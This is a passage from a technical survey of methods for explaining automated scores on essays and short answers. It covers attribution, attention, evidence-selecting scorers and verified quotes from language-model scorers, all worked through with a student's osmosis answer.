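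*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proved that some popular attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model behaves. The result covers any method that is both *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. It is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of its attributions for each.

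For example, suppose an essay contains four technical terms, and the baseline is an essay with none. Scorer A adds 0.25 points for each term. Scorer B adds 1 point for each of the first two terms and subtracts 0.5 for each one after that. Both add 1 point in total, so a complete method must give the terms a total attribution of +1 under either scorer. But a fifth term would raise A's score by 0.25 and lower B's by 0.5, so a student who took the +1 as advice to use more technical terms would do worse under B.

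The theorems extend this to flexible classes of models, including neural networks. Models with the same attribution can respond in opposite ways to a change in the input, so the attribution alone can't show which way a particular model will respond. An attribution for a particular scorer may still be informative, but users can't assume that it is without testing the scorer.

The proof covers features that can take many values, such as a count or a pixel's brightness, so it does not apply to a sentence that is either present or absent. The experiments use images and data tables rather than text. The osmosis answer still has a similar gap. S1 and S3 both have a Shapley value of 1, but only deleting S3 lowers the score.

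Some of these measurements are still useful. If a scorer is linear, its weights describe its behaviour completely. A gradient correctly predicts the effect of a tiny change. Direct tests also remain available, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know about the model, then evaluating it repeatedly to find out. For example, if a reviewer suspects that the vocabulary in S4 earned a point, someone can replace S4 with a plainly worded sentence that also lacks a consequence and score the answer again.

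### Attribution for prompted language models

When a language model scores an answer, the answer is part of its context, the text the model receives along with its instructions. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapts the linear approach to this setting. It removes random sets of sentences from the context, giving each sentence a 50% chance of staying, and calculates how likely the model would be to produce its original response from the remaining sentences. It then fits a linear model to these results that gives most sentences a weight of zero.

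That last step lets the method work with few altered versions. In one example, the context had 98 sentences, and 32 altered versions were enough for a good fit because only two sentences mattered much. Across summaries and question answering, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that the method with 32 versions matched or beat the alternatives they tried. But a holistic essay score may depend a little on nearly every paragraph, which would make it much less safe to assume that most weights are zero.

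*Tokengeist* (2026) tested longer material. Its conversations had a median of 77 sentences, but the method fitted its weights to only 64 altered versions. Many different sets of weights can fit so few observations, and the preference for zeros favors a set that gives weight to only a few sentences. An unmarked sentence in an AI transcript may therefore have affected the score without the fit detecting it.

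Measuring the probability of the original response can also give a positive attribution to a passage that lowered the expected score, which is the sum of each possible score multiplied by its probability. Suppose again that the osmosis answer includes the false statement "Osmosis requires energy from the cell". A language model gives the answer 3 points with probability 0.8 and 4 points with probability 0.2, and removing the statement reverses these probabilities. The statement made the actual score of 3 more likely, so its attribution is positive, ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 1.39, even though it lowered the expected score from 3.8 to 3.2. A developer who wants to highlight what earned points should measure the expected score instead.

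Later work has mostly tried to make leave-one-out deletion cheaper. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combine several shortcuts:

- They store calculations for the text before the deleted passage and reuse them, which saves about half the work without changing the result.
- They delete whole paragraphs first, and test individual sentences only in the paragraphs with the largest effects.
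- They use a smaller model from the same family to estimate how the large model would respond.

Together these can make the calculation more than 300 times faster. The paragraph step assumes that the effect of deleting a paragraph is close to the sum of its sentences' separate effects. On a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the correlation between the two was 0.97. The assumption fails for S1 and S2, since deleting both lowers the score by 2 points but their separate effects add up to 0. The paragraph test would correctly show that the pair matters, but the sentence test would then give both sentences a zero. Using a smaller model for scoring carries a different risk, because a model that approximates the large one well on ordinary questions may not have the same shortcuts.

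Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate all the leave-one-out values together. They fade passages out by reducing the attention the model can give them, rather than deleting them. The gradient at the full text shows how the output starts to change as each passage fades. The rate of change usually varies as fading continues, so they also fade random mixtures of passages to estimate how it varies. Finally, they individually test the passages whose estimates are most uncertain.

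If the higher-order effects shrink fast enough, a condition called stability, the number of model calls depends on the accuracy required and not on the length of the text. For an error of about ε, the number of calls grows in proportion to √log(1/ε) ÷ ε, and Liaw and colleagues prove that no method with the same access to the model can do substantially better. The method could therefore be very useful for hour-long lessons and AI transcripts, but so far they have tested it only on a small retrieval task with a model of about a billion parameters. It also requires gradients, which developers can't get from a scorer they reach only through a company's interface. And because it estimates the leave-one-out value, S1 and S2 would still get 0.

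In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) found that a passage can also get a low value because the model already learned its content in training. They trained models on some of the material that later appeared in the context, and compared attributions before and after. They argue that a faithful method should rank the passages the same way both times. With Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43 (1 is perfect agreement) for the four methods they tested, including ContextCite and AttriBoT.

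Trinh and colleagues regard this as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it when the model has already learned the content. For a score highlight, the low value may be right. Suppose a scorer still awards the 2 process points after S1 and S2 are removed, because the model fills in the explanation from biology it learned in training. Then those sentences did not move the score, and the developer has found a serious fault, because the scorer would give students credit for an explanation they didn't write.

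Their experiments also show the pattern of S1 and S2 in real models, where a passage can be enough to produce an output without being necessary for it. On its own, the passage that the TokenShapley method ranked highest recovered 46% of the accuracy that Llama 3 8B gained from the full context. Removing that passage reduced the gain by only 6%, because the remaining passages could supply the same information.

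### The dispute over attention

Developers might avoid these extra calls by using attention weights, which the model already calculates. Language models and encoders such as BERT update their representation of each word by mixing in information from other words, and the attention weights determine how much comes from each. To get a value for a sentence, developers can add up the weights on its words and average over the model's attention heads, the parallel units that each produce a set of weights. This method assumes that a word with more weight has more influence on the output.

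Researchers argued about that assumption in three 2019 papers. According to *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not correlate well with other measures of importance, such as gradients. Jain and Wallace could also often change the weights a lot without changing the output much. If quite different weights lead to the same prediction, it is hard to see why one set should count as the reason for it. Serrano and Smith set individual weights to zero and found that a weight's size helped predict the effect, but gradients predicted it better.

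Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention can provide *an* explanation, even if it isn't the only one. A model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so replacing the weights afterwards doesn't show that the original ones were irrelevant. They also found that alternative weights which preserved a model's predictions worked poorly as a guide for a simpler model, which suggests that the original weights had captured something useful.

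Later experiments suggest that both sides were partly right. In the 2024 tests of ContextCite, average attention did almost as well as deletion for Llama-3-8B but quite poorly for Phi-3-mini, and a developer couldn't have known in advance which result to expect.

The 2025 method, AT2, starts from the observation that attention heads do different jobs. In an example about an American football match, one head focused on the distances of the field goals in question, while others focused on unrelated text. AT2 learns how far to trust each head:

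attribution(i) = Σ θₕ × attentionₕ(i)

The sum runs over all heads h, and the coefficients θₕ are those that best predict the effects of deletions. Learning them took 2,000 examples with 32 deletions each, or 64,000 calls. After that, attributing a new response took less than half as long as a single call, and the results were about as good as those from many deletions. The results were about as good when the training examples came from a general collection instead of the task itself.

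So attention contains usable information about influence, but researchers needed deletions to extract it. The dispute has also narrowed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues test whether attention can predict the effect of removing a passage, which is only one of the things people meant by "explanation" in 2019, but it is the relevant one for a score highlight. A developer who wants to use plain attention weights should first compare them with deletions on the actual scorer. Training the attention on passages that people have marked is different because it changes the scorer.

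### Turning numbers into a highlight

To turn a list of numbers into coloured text, developers can mark every span above a threshold or the k spans with the highest values. Cohen-Wang and colleagues count a sentence as relevant if removing it changes the probability of the response by a factor of at least 2. Liu and colleagues use a statistical test for outliers, so the number of marked passages can vary between texts.

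These rules can matter as much as the attribution method. In the osmosis answer, a threshold of 0.5 marks S3 and S4 with leave-one-out values and every sentence with Shapley values. If a product marks only the top two sentences by Shapley value, the choice is arbitrary because the values are tied, and S4 might be left out.

Most neural scorers work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but a reader needs a longer unit. *ExASAG* (Törnqvist, Mahamud and colleagues, 2023) used SHAP and integrated gradients to explain pass-or-fail marks for data-mining exam answers. It added up the token values within each word, then averaged the word values in each sentence. It left out stopwords, common words such as "the" and "is", because these could make the average for a long sentence look neutral. It then selected the sentences with the highest averages for a satisfactory answer and the lowest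 for an unsatisfactory one. The number of sentences selected matched the number that a human annotator had marked, which is not available in a live product.

Leaving out stopwords makes a highlight look more sensible, but it can also hide a fault in the scorer. The second scorer that Parekh and colleagues examined gave much of its credit to stopwords, and a display that left them out would have shown topic words instead. Averaging the points per word can also highlight a sentence that contributed less to the score. If each word in a three-word sentence adds 0.2 points and each word in a ten-word sentence adds 0.1, the shorter sentence gets the highlight because its average is higher, even though it contributed 0.6 points and the longer one contributed 1.

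### How Revision Assistant chose its sentences

The education company Turnitin built many of these choices into Revision Assistant, a writing tool for schools. *Formative Essay Feedback Using Predictive Scoring Models* (Woods, Adamson and colleagues, 2017) describes how it worked. Students submitted a draft, received scores from 1 to 4 on four criteria, such as organisation and use of evidence, and saw up to four highlighted sentences with comments. They could then revise and submit again.

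The scorer was a regression on many simple features, including counts of words, short word sequences and parts of speech. For each criterion, it produced a probability for each of the four scores. The tool deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much probability moved to scores below the predicted one and how much moved to scores above it. Measuring probabilities detects small effects, since deleting a single sentence rarely changes an essay's score by a whole point.

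Suppose the probabilities of scores 1 to 4 are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, so the predicted score is 3. Deleting a sentence changes them to 0.15, 0.35, 0.4 and 0.1. The predicted score is still 3, but the sentence was helping, because without it the probability of a lower score rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and the probability of a higher one falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

Most sentences raise the score a little, however, so the tool compared each one with the typical effect of sentences in a large collection of essays. Sentences that raised the score much more than usual were candidates for praise, while those that raised it less than usual or lowered it were candidates for criticism. A student could therefore see a sentence marked as weak even though it had raised the score.

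Longer essays tend to get higher scores, and an earlier version of the tool always rated very long sentences as strong and very short ones as weak. To correct for this, Woods and colleagues made essay length a separate feature of the scorer and held it constant when they deleted a sentence. This is sensible for feedback, since students shouldn't learn to pad their essays, but it also means that the highlights did not show everything that moved the score. A reviewer could not have learned from the highlights that a rambling sentence raised a score only by making the essay longer.

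The tool selected sentences with large effects on the score, subject to limits on the number, variety and distribution of comments. It matched these sentences to comments drawn from a collection of over a thousand by writing instructors. The comments did not describe what the scorer had detected, so a student might read advice about evidence next to a sentence whose word sequences had affected the score.

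The evaluation mostly tested whether the feedback seemed useful. Three members of the product team compared highlights for 50 essays without knowing which method had produced them, and tended to prefer the new method to the earlier one. Between October 2016 and May 2017, more than 79,000 students submitted over 937,000 valid drafts. By the seventh draft, their total score across the four criteria had risen by an average of 2.6 points. The same scorer was used to select the sentences and measure this gain, so the gain could reflect better writing, changes that suited the scorer, or both. There was also no comparison group, and students might have improved just by revising.

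Students rated about 8% of the comments. They called 88% of the rated positive comments and 72% of the rated critical ones helpful. Critical comments were more likely to get a good rating when they were on sentences with a larger estimated influence. This is mild evidence that the deletions identified sentences worth revising, although students chose which comments to rate.

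## Scorers that select evidence first

Revision Assistant scored an essay first and then estimated which sentences had affected the score. Developers can reverse this order by building a scorer that selects passages and then computes the score from them. The highlights then show the passages used in the calculation, so there is no need to estimate them afterwards.

### Select, then predict

Lei and colleagues proposed an influential version of this design in 2016. A *selector* processes the full text and decides which words to keep. A *predictor* receives only those words and produces the output. Jacovi and Goldberg write this as

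output = predictor(h ⊙ x), with h = selector(x)

Here x is the text, h is a mask with a 1 for each word kept and a 0 for each word dropped, and ⊙ means applying the mask to the text.

Suppose the selector keeps S1, S3 and S4 of the osmosis answer, and the predictor gives them 4 points. The predictor never received S2, so S2's wording can't have affected its calculation. This is why researchers usually accept such highlights as faithful. The split also helps locate errors. If a student wrote a valid consequence and got no credit, the selector may have dropped it. If S4 earned a point it didn't deserve, the selector sent the predictor a real candidate for credit, and the predictor scored it wrongly.

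The design does not show how much each selected passage contributed to the score. If the selector kept all four sentences, removing S1 would still leave the score at 4.

These scorers are harder to train than ordinary ones because the choice to keep or drop a word has no gradient. Lei and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the selector and predictor together. The selector tries out masks and gets a reward when the predictor does well with them. FRESH, a method that Jain and colleagues published in 2020, trains the two parts one after the other.

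### Justification cues in short answers

Mizumoto, Ouchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analytic Score Prediction and Justification Identification in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, applied a related idea to exam marking. Their system has to predict the points for each criterion and find the justification cue for them. The data are 2,100 answers by Japanese high-school students to each of six reading-comprehension questions. The original raters had recorded only total scores, so expert annotators added the cues and the points for each criterion, making sure the points added up to the original total.

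The model works in four steps:

1. A neural network processes the answer in both directions and turns each word t into a list of numbers, hₜ, that also reflects the words around it.
2. For each criterion m, the model gives each word an attention weight αₘ,ₜ and forms the mixture oₘ = Σ αₘ,ₜ hₜ.
3. It converts the mixture into a value between 0 and 1, and multiplies this by the maximum points for the criterion. A value of 0.7 on a 3-point criterion gives 2.1, which rounds to 2.
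4. It adds up the points for all criteria. If deductions for spelling and similar flaws would make the total negative, the total is 0.

Training the attention on human cues adds a second penalty to the usual one for wrong scores:

loss = (predicted score − human score)² + λ Σ (αₘ,ₜ − cueₘ,ₜ)²

The cue value is 1 for a word the annotator marked and 0 for any other word, and λ sets how much the cues matter. When a criterion earns no points, there is no cue, so the model learns to attend to a dummy word at the end of the answer.

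With cues for 100 answers per question, the F1 score for finding cues rose from 0.35 to 0.76. Agreement on the total score also improved, but mainly when there were few training answers:

| What the model learned from | QWK with 100 answers | QWK with 1,600 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Total scores only | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Points for each criterion | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Points and cues for each criterion | 0.78 | 0.89 |

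Both of the other scorers beat the opaque scorer in the first row. But they also had more information from human markers, and with 1,600 answers nearly all of the gain came from the points.

Mizumoto and colleagues also looked at the question with the lowest agreement. QWK for the criterion points was 0.84 when more than 70% of the words the model marked were in the human cue, and 0.18 when fewer than half were. They conclude that marking cues and scoring answers benefit each other. The gap could also arise because a vaguely worded answer is hard both to mark for cues and to score.

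Highlights are less closely linked to scores here than in select-then-predict. The model calculates the score from all the words, but the display marks only those whose attention weight is within a set distance of the highest. If four words have weights of 0.4, 0.35, 0.2 and 0.05, and the distance is 0.1, the display marks the first two, although the other two supply a quarter of the mixture from which the model calculates the score.

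### Predicting the cue first

A 2022 successor made the selection strict. For each criterion, one fine-tuned BERT model marks the words that belong to the cue. A second BERT model, without fine-tuning, turns the full answer into 768 numbers per word. The system keeps only the numbers for the cue words and takes the largest value in each of the 768 positions. A set of decision trees then predicts the points from the result. If the first model marks no words, the answer gets 0 for that criterion.

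With 400 training answers per question, this system reached an average QWK of 0.88, about the same as the agreement between human annotators. It reached 0.71 without cues and 0.96 with the annotators' own cues.

Some of the extra accuracy in that last figure probably came from empty cues rather than from better passages. Annotators mark a cue only when a criterion earns points, so an empty cue means a score of 0.

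Both systems need people to mark cues, which is expensive. In *Enhancing Multi-Domain Automatic Short Answer Grading through an Explainable Neuro-Symbolic Pipeline*, Künnecke, Filighera and colleagues (2024) tried to do without this marking. They used answers to 26 English questions from a university course on communication networks and six German questions from training for small paid jobs. Simple programs compared parts of each answer with the rubric, for example by looking for shared word stems or similar meaning. A statistical model combined the programs' results into a probability that each word belonged to a cue, and the researchers trained neural networks on these probabilities.

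They tried two ways of finding cues. In token classification, the network labels each word of the answer. In span prediction, it receives one rubric item at a time and returns the start and end of the best-matching passage. The system then measures how similar the cues are to each rubric item, and a decision tree for the question turns these similarities into a score.

Span prediction had a root mean squared error of 0.07 for English and 0.09 for German, on a scale from 0 to 1. The errors for mBART, an opaque language model fine-tuned on the same collection, were 0.37 and 0.33. Results varied greatly by question. When Künnecke and colleagues treated the scores as nine classes, F1 was perfect for some questions and 0.03 for the worst one.

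A simpler rule, which awards the points for every rubric item with a similarity above a threshold, did worse than mBART. Teachers could easily check that rule, but a decision tree is harder to follow, and an ordinary tree doesn't guarantee that a closer match to the rubric earns more points.

Token classification found no cue in 217 cases, compared with four for span prediction. In those 217 cases every similarity was zero, so for each question, the tree had to give all such answers the same score, whatever they contained.

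The span predictor's figure of four may be so far below 217 only because it cannot leave a criterion blank. In development tests, it marked an average of one cue per incorrect answer, covering 42% of the words, while token classification marked 0.3 cues, covering 8%. The span predictor also returned the same passage repeatedly, with an average of 1.8 duplicates per answer. When looking for a consequence in the osmosis answer, it would probably return S4 or S2, although the correct result is an empty cue.

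### AnalyticScore: from answers to a checklist

Kim and colleagues built AnalyticScore to show that a scorer can satisfy their four principles. It replaces passages with a checklist.

First, a language model (GPT-4.1) examines students' answers to a question and lists 15 statements that occur in them, called analytic components. For one question with a two-part scoring scheme, it lists 15 for each part. The developers can review this list. Second, a smaller language model gives the answer a label for each component: 2 if the answer contains a direct paraphrase of it, 1 for a partial paraphrase and 0 for none. It repeats each labelling until one label has come up three times, so an answer needs at least 45 labellings. Third, an ordinal logistic regression adds up a learned weight for each label and compares the sum with a series of thresholds:

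η = Σ wᵢ,ₗₐᵦₑₗ₍ᵢ₎

Only the third step uses human scores. Each label, including 0, has its own weight, so the scorer can subtract points for a missing component and show the reason, which a highlight in the student's text can't do.

For the osmosis question, suppose one component is "water moves to the more concentrated solution", with a weight of 2 for a direct paraphrase. Two others, "roots take in water from the soil" and "osmosis involves turgor pressure", have weights of 1. All other weights are 0, and the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. The weights sum to 4, which is above all four thresholds, so the score is 4.

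A reviewer would see that turgor pressure had added a point, but the label is correct because S4 states that osmosis involves turgor pressure. Someone who only checked the labels would therefore leave the score at 4. The mistake is that the component has any weight, which can happen because the components come from students' answers rather than from the rubric. In the training answers, students who mentioned turgor pressure may usually have stated a real consequence too. If the component came from the rubric, such as "states a consequence", the reviewer could fix the score by correcting the label.

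Kim and colleagues compared AnalyticScore with opaque scorers on the ten questions in ASAP-SAS. The table shows average QWK:

| Scorer | All questions | Science | Informational reading | Literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnalyticScore | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted with the rubric and examples | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned with the rubric | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
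| Human markers | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

The checklist therefore lowers performance by about 0.06 on average, and by more for literature. A stronger language model might improve the labels, but the regression can still only add up weights and compare the sum with thresholds. Suppose a trait and its evidence earn 2 points together and nothing alone, while a third component always earns 1 point. To score the trait and its evidence higher than the trait and the third component, the regression would have to give the evidence a larger weight than the third component. But then the evidence alone would earn at least 1 point, although it should earn nothing. The regression can follow this scoring rule only if one component already combines the trait and its evidence.

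To make labelling less expensive, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a stronger model's labels. Average QWK with this smaller model was 0.71. They also had seven people label 50 answer-component pairs in each subject area. The small model agreed well with the majority overall (QWK of 0.72 to 0.90), but its F1 score for partial paraphrases was only about 0.2, which is a reason for reviewers to check those labels first.

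Opaque scorers also have trouble with partly correct work. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models on two biology questions (*Proceedings of the 21st Workshop on Innovative Use of NLP for Building Educational Applications*, Association for Computational Linguistics, 2026). All of them agreed well with an expert on fully correct and fully incorrect answers, but much less on partly correct ones. A fine-tuned BERT-style model did best on the partly correct answers, and prompted models given few examples did worst.

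### Scoring an essay sentence by sentence

A checklist of statements suits short answers about content better than essays. *Through the Sentence Lens* (Mora Melanchthon, Keller and Horbach, 2026) uses the sentence as the unit instead. Human markers have scored the essays but not the individual sentences, so the researchers remove parts of the essay and use the effect to estimate a "pseudo score" for each sentence, a method called ablation. They then train models to predict these scores.

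Tests on two essay collections, ASAP and MEWS, showed a trade-off between sentence-level detail and essay-level accuracy. For language quality, most of the sentence-level models performed about as well as the essay-level scorer. For content, the approach did better on questions with shorter texts.

This pattern makes sense, since a grammatical mistake is visible within one sentence, while the value of a point often depends on what the writer has already said. In the osmosis answer, S2 is worth 2 points without S1 and nothing with it, so no fixed set of pseudo scores works. If the scores came from leave-one-out deletion, S1 and S2 would both get 0, and the model would learn that a correct explanation is worth nothing. If each got 2, the four sentences would add up to 6 instead of 4. If each got 1, the total would be right, but a student who wrote only S1 would lose a point.

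S4 would get 1 point under any of these schemes. A reviewer who saw "+1" next to it could reasonably ask what the point was for. But the pseudo scores start from a score for the full essay, so any shortcut in the scores used for training can pass into the sentence scores.

### Where the guarantee runs out

In a select-then-predict scorer, the predictor receives only the selected words. But the selector has processed the whole text, so its choice of words can carry information beyond their meaning. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an extreme case, which they call a Trojan explanation, where the selector keeps words near the beginning of a text for one class and near the end for another. The predictor could then identify the class from the words' position and ignore their meaning.

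Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether real masks contain such signals by training a separate classifier on the masks alone, without any words. For film reviews, it matched the output of Lei and colleagues' model 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing. For news articles in four categories, it matched 41% of the time, against 25% for guessing. On a third collection, it did no better than chance. They point out that these results show only that the design doesn't prevent the predictor from using the signal, and don't prove that it did.

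The same test needs care with exam scores, because a mask should reveal something about the points for a criterion. If the criterion asks for a consequence and the answer gives none, there is nothing to select. A fairer test would compare only answers that contain a cue for the criterion, and check whether the cue's length or position still predicts the points.

A selector can also determine the score using one passage but pass on another. In the osmosis answer, the selector might treat the consequence as present because of the technical terms in S4, but send S2 to the predictor because S2 looks more like a consequence. The predictor may have learned during training to award the point whenever it receives a passage for this criterion. It would then do so here, and the reviewer would see S2 highlighted. The predictor used only S2, but without S4 the selector would have sent nothing and the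 score would have been 3. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector. To detect it, developers have to delete S4 and rerun the whole system, including the selector.

In the 2022 cue model, words outside the cue can also affect the score. The model selects words after BERT has processed the full answer, so the numbers representing a selected word can reflect the words around it. Suppose a student writes "It is a myth that water moves towards the more concentrated solution", and the system highlights everything after "that". The numbers for "water" and "moves" may reflect the word "myth", and the scorer may correctly give no points. The reviewer would see a correct statement highlighted next to a 0.

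Developers could close this leak by running BERT again on the marked words alone. The scorer would then have no access to "myth" and would probably award the points. So the leak can make the score more accurate while making the highlight more misleading.

AnalyticScore's regression is fully open to inspection, but the language model that assigns the labels processes the entire answer and doesn't record which passage led to each label. The model writes out some reasoning first, but the system discards it. A reviewer can see that the label "states a consequence" added a point, but has to search the answer for the supposed consequence.

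### Replies and repairs

One response is to train the two parts separately, as FRESH does, to stop them from learning a private code together. In Jacovi and Goldberg's test, FRESH's masks revealed less than those of Lei and colleagues' model on four of the five collections where both had results, but still revealed more than chance on all five.

Training the selector on human cues doesn't rule out a dominant selector. It may even encourage one, because it rewards the selector for showing the passage a person would mark, regardless of what led the selector to predict a high or low score.

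Jacovi and Goldberg propose changing the order to predict, select, verify. The predictor first scores the full text. The selector then looks for passages that support this score, and the system checks that the predictor gives the same score from those passages alone. This does not reduce accuracy, because the score is the one the original scorer would have given. The highlighted passages are evidence for the score in their sense, but they do not summarize everything that contributed to it.

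For the osmosis answer, S1, S3 and S4 would pass the check, as would S2, S3 and S4, because each set still scores 4. A reviewer therefore needs a reason to prefer one set, and Jacovi and Goldberg suggest choosing evidence that explains why the model gave this result rather than a particular alternative. For an exam score, the obvious alternative is the score just below it. To explain why the answer got 4 and not 3, the system could highlight S3 or S4, since removing either one lowers the total to 3. It could highlight only S4 to explain why the answer got the consequence point.

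## Quotations a language model gives for its own score

A prompted language model can score an answer and quote its evidence in one response. This is probably the easiest way to put highlights next to scores, because developers don't have to calculate attributions, train a selector or pay people to mark passages. But the model has the full answer in its context when it writes the score, so the score can depend on sentences that the model doesn't quote.

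In a typical setup, a program splits the answer into numbered sentences and adds them to a prompt that contains the rubric. The prompt asks for the points on each criterion, the number of a sentence that justifies them, and a quote copied word for word. A second program then searches that sentence for the quote, and the display colours the words if it finds them. For the osmosis answer, a scorer might return this record:

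| Criterion | Points | Sentence | Quote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 2 | S1 | "water moves through a partially permeable membrane" |
| Example | 1 | S3 | "water passing from the soil into the root hairs" |
| Consequence | 1 | S4 | "turgor pressure, solute potential and the plasma membrane" |

All three quotes are in the answer, so all three would appear as highlights. Developers can also ask for fewer quotes, such as the best two for the whole answer, and for the evidence to come before or after the points.

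### How RULERS checks its quotes

In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a more elaborate version called RULERS, which works with an ordinary language model without further training.

The first phase aims to stop the model from interpreting the rubric differently for each essay. A language model converts the rubric into a fixed specification, which the system reuses for every essay. The system also stores a hash of the specification file, a short code that would reveal any later change. For the ASAP 2.0 essays, the specification splits the single holistic score into four traits: position, evidence, organisation and language. It has 20 checklist items, such as "States a clear position responding to the prompt".

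In the second phase, the model gives each item a 0 if it is absent, a 1 if it is partly present and a 2 if it is clearly present. The system turns these decisions into a fraction for each trait:

fraction = sum of the decisions ÷ (2 × number of items)

It then converts the fraction to the trait's scale and rounds the result. For example, if a trait has five items with decisions of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, the fraction is 6/10, which gives 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4 on a scale from 1 to 6.

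The model must also provide evidence, and the kind depends on the checklist item. An item about whether the position is clear needs a quote from one sentence, while an item about how the argument develops needs a passage from a paragraph. For overall flow, the model writes a short diagnosis and adds supporting passages. If no quote could settle an item, the model keeps its decision but lowers its confidence or flags the item for human review. Hong and colleagues generated the ASAP 2.0 checklist three times, and on average only 6 of the 20 items called for a quote from a single sentence.

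A program checks that each quote is an exact substring of the sentence the model named. In a worked example, a student urges readers to join the Seagoing Cowboys, a volunteer programme that helped people overseas after the Second World War. The model gives the position item a 2 and quotes "I think that you should defineatly join the Saegoing Cowboys", keeping the student's spelling. All eight pieces of evidence for this essay pass the check. But the prompt sets a fixed number of pieces per trait, here two, so at least 12 of the 20 decisions have no evidence of their own.

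The third phase calibrates the result to human scores, because a language model may be consistently stricter or more generous than human markers. The developers fit a regression to the trait scores and several other measurements, using 200 essays that people have scored. They then convert each predicted value to a score by its rank. For example, an essay whose predicted value is higher than 60% of the predictions for those 200 essays receives the score at the same position among the human scores. The Seagoing Cowboys essay has trait scores of 4, 4, 3 and 3 and a final score of 4, which matches the human score.

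Essay length is one of the other measurements in that example. The regression also uses squares and products of its inputs, so the effect of a higher trait score can depend on length, and no quote has a fixed value in points. A reviewer could therefore verify every quote and still not know what raised or lowered the final score.

### Whether the evidence step improves the scores

RULERS agrees with human markers much more closely than a simple prompt does. With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, it reaches a QWK of 0.71 on ASAP 2.0. Asking the same model for a single score gives 0.46, or 0.54 with the same calibration as RULERS. The advantage of RULERS is less consistent on a collection of rated summaries, where a simpler checklist method did better with both Llama models tested.

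To find out how much each part contributes, Hong and colleagues removed them one at a time. Without the evidence step, the model still makes the checklist decisions, but it doesn't have to quote anything and the system doesn't verify anything. The table shows QWK with standard errors, which estimate the uncertainty from the choice of test texts:

| Collection | Full RULERS | Without the evidence step | Fall |
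|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 (essays) | 0.708 ± 0.006 | 0.683 ± 0.041 | 0.02 |
| SummHF (summaries) | 0.398 ± 0.031 | 0.374 ± 0.026 | 0.02 |
| DREsS (essays by learners of English) | 0.529 ± 0.020 | 0.509 ± 0.022 | 0.02 |
| WebNLG (texts generated from data) | 0.614 ± 0.029 | 0.561 ± 0.032 | 0.05 |

If we treat the two figures in each row as independent, the falls are only 0.6 to 1.2 times the standard error of the difference. Comparing the two versions text by text might be more precise. Agreement fell in all four cases, so the step may well help a little. But removing either of the other parts lowered agreement more on every collection, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of quoting from that of verifying the quotes.

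*AutoSCORE* (2025) goes further and has one language-model agent list evidence for each part of the rubric before another assigns the score. When Hong and colleagues ran this method on ASAP 2.0, its QWK was 0.47 with GPT-4o-mini, about the same as for a simple prompt. With the larger GPT-4o, it was 0.39, compared with 0.44 for a simple prompt. So finding the evidence first doesn't reliably make essay scores more accurate, at least with these older models, and the better reason to ask for quotes is that a reviewer can check them.

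### Three checks on a quote

A reviewer would want to know whether a quote is in the assessed text, whether it supports the criterion, and whether it influenced the score. String matching shows only whether the quote is in the text.

One checklist item asks whether the Seagoing Cowboys essay orders its reasons in a coherent progression. The model scored this item 1 and cited a sentence in which the student writes that people should join "for a few different reasons". The sentence is in the essay, but it only announces the reasons, so it can't show whether they are in a sensible order.

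Exact matching can also reject useful evidence. If the model had corrected "defineatly" to "definitely", the quote would have failed, though any reviewer would have recognised the passage. And a quote can match exactly but misrepresent the answer. For example, "Water moves towards the more concentrated solution" could come from an answer that calls this a myth. Showing the full sentence around each quote would solve that problem.

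The number of quotes requested also affects which sentences are marked. If the developers ask for only the two best quotes from the osmosis answer, the scorer can return S1 and S3, which both earned points, and leave S4 unmarked.

Now suppose the developers demand a quote for every point awarded. The scorer has to put something next to the consequence point:

- If it quotes S4, the reviewer can see that the sentence doesn't state a consequence.
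- If it quotes S2, the reviewer can see the same thing, even though S2 had no influence on that point.
- If it invents a sentence about plant cells becoming firm, string matching rejects the quote.

In all three cases, the reviewer focuses on the criterion that the scorer got wrong. The rule doesn't help with points that a scorer wrongly withholds, because withholding a point requires no quote.

Someone still has to judge whether each quote supports its criterion, since an accurate score doesn't guarantee that it does. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar ability outside scoring. It asked 20 models 1,897 questions about long PDF documents and required them to mark the region of the page that supported each answer. Three models averaged 86 or 87 out of 100 for their answers, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave both a correct answer and a correct region on 76% of questions,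 GPT-5.4 on 59% and Qwen3.6-Plus on 18%. Drawing a box on a page is harder than naming a numbered sentence, so these gaps may be larger than they would be in essay scoring, but they are still a reason to test a scorer's quotes separately from its scores.

To find out whether a quote influenced the score, researchers have to change the text, for example by deleting the quoted passage or planting a misleading cue.

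### Evidence before or after the score

A language model writes its response one piece at a time, and each piece can depend on what it has already written. The quotes can therefore affect the score only if the model writes them first. Even then, the model may already have been likely to give that score before it wrote any quotes.

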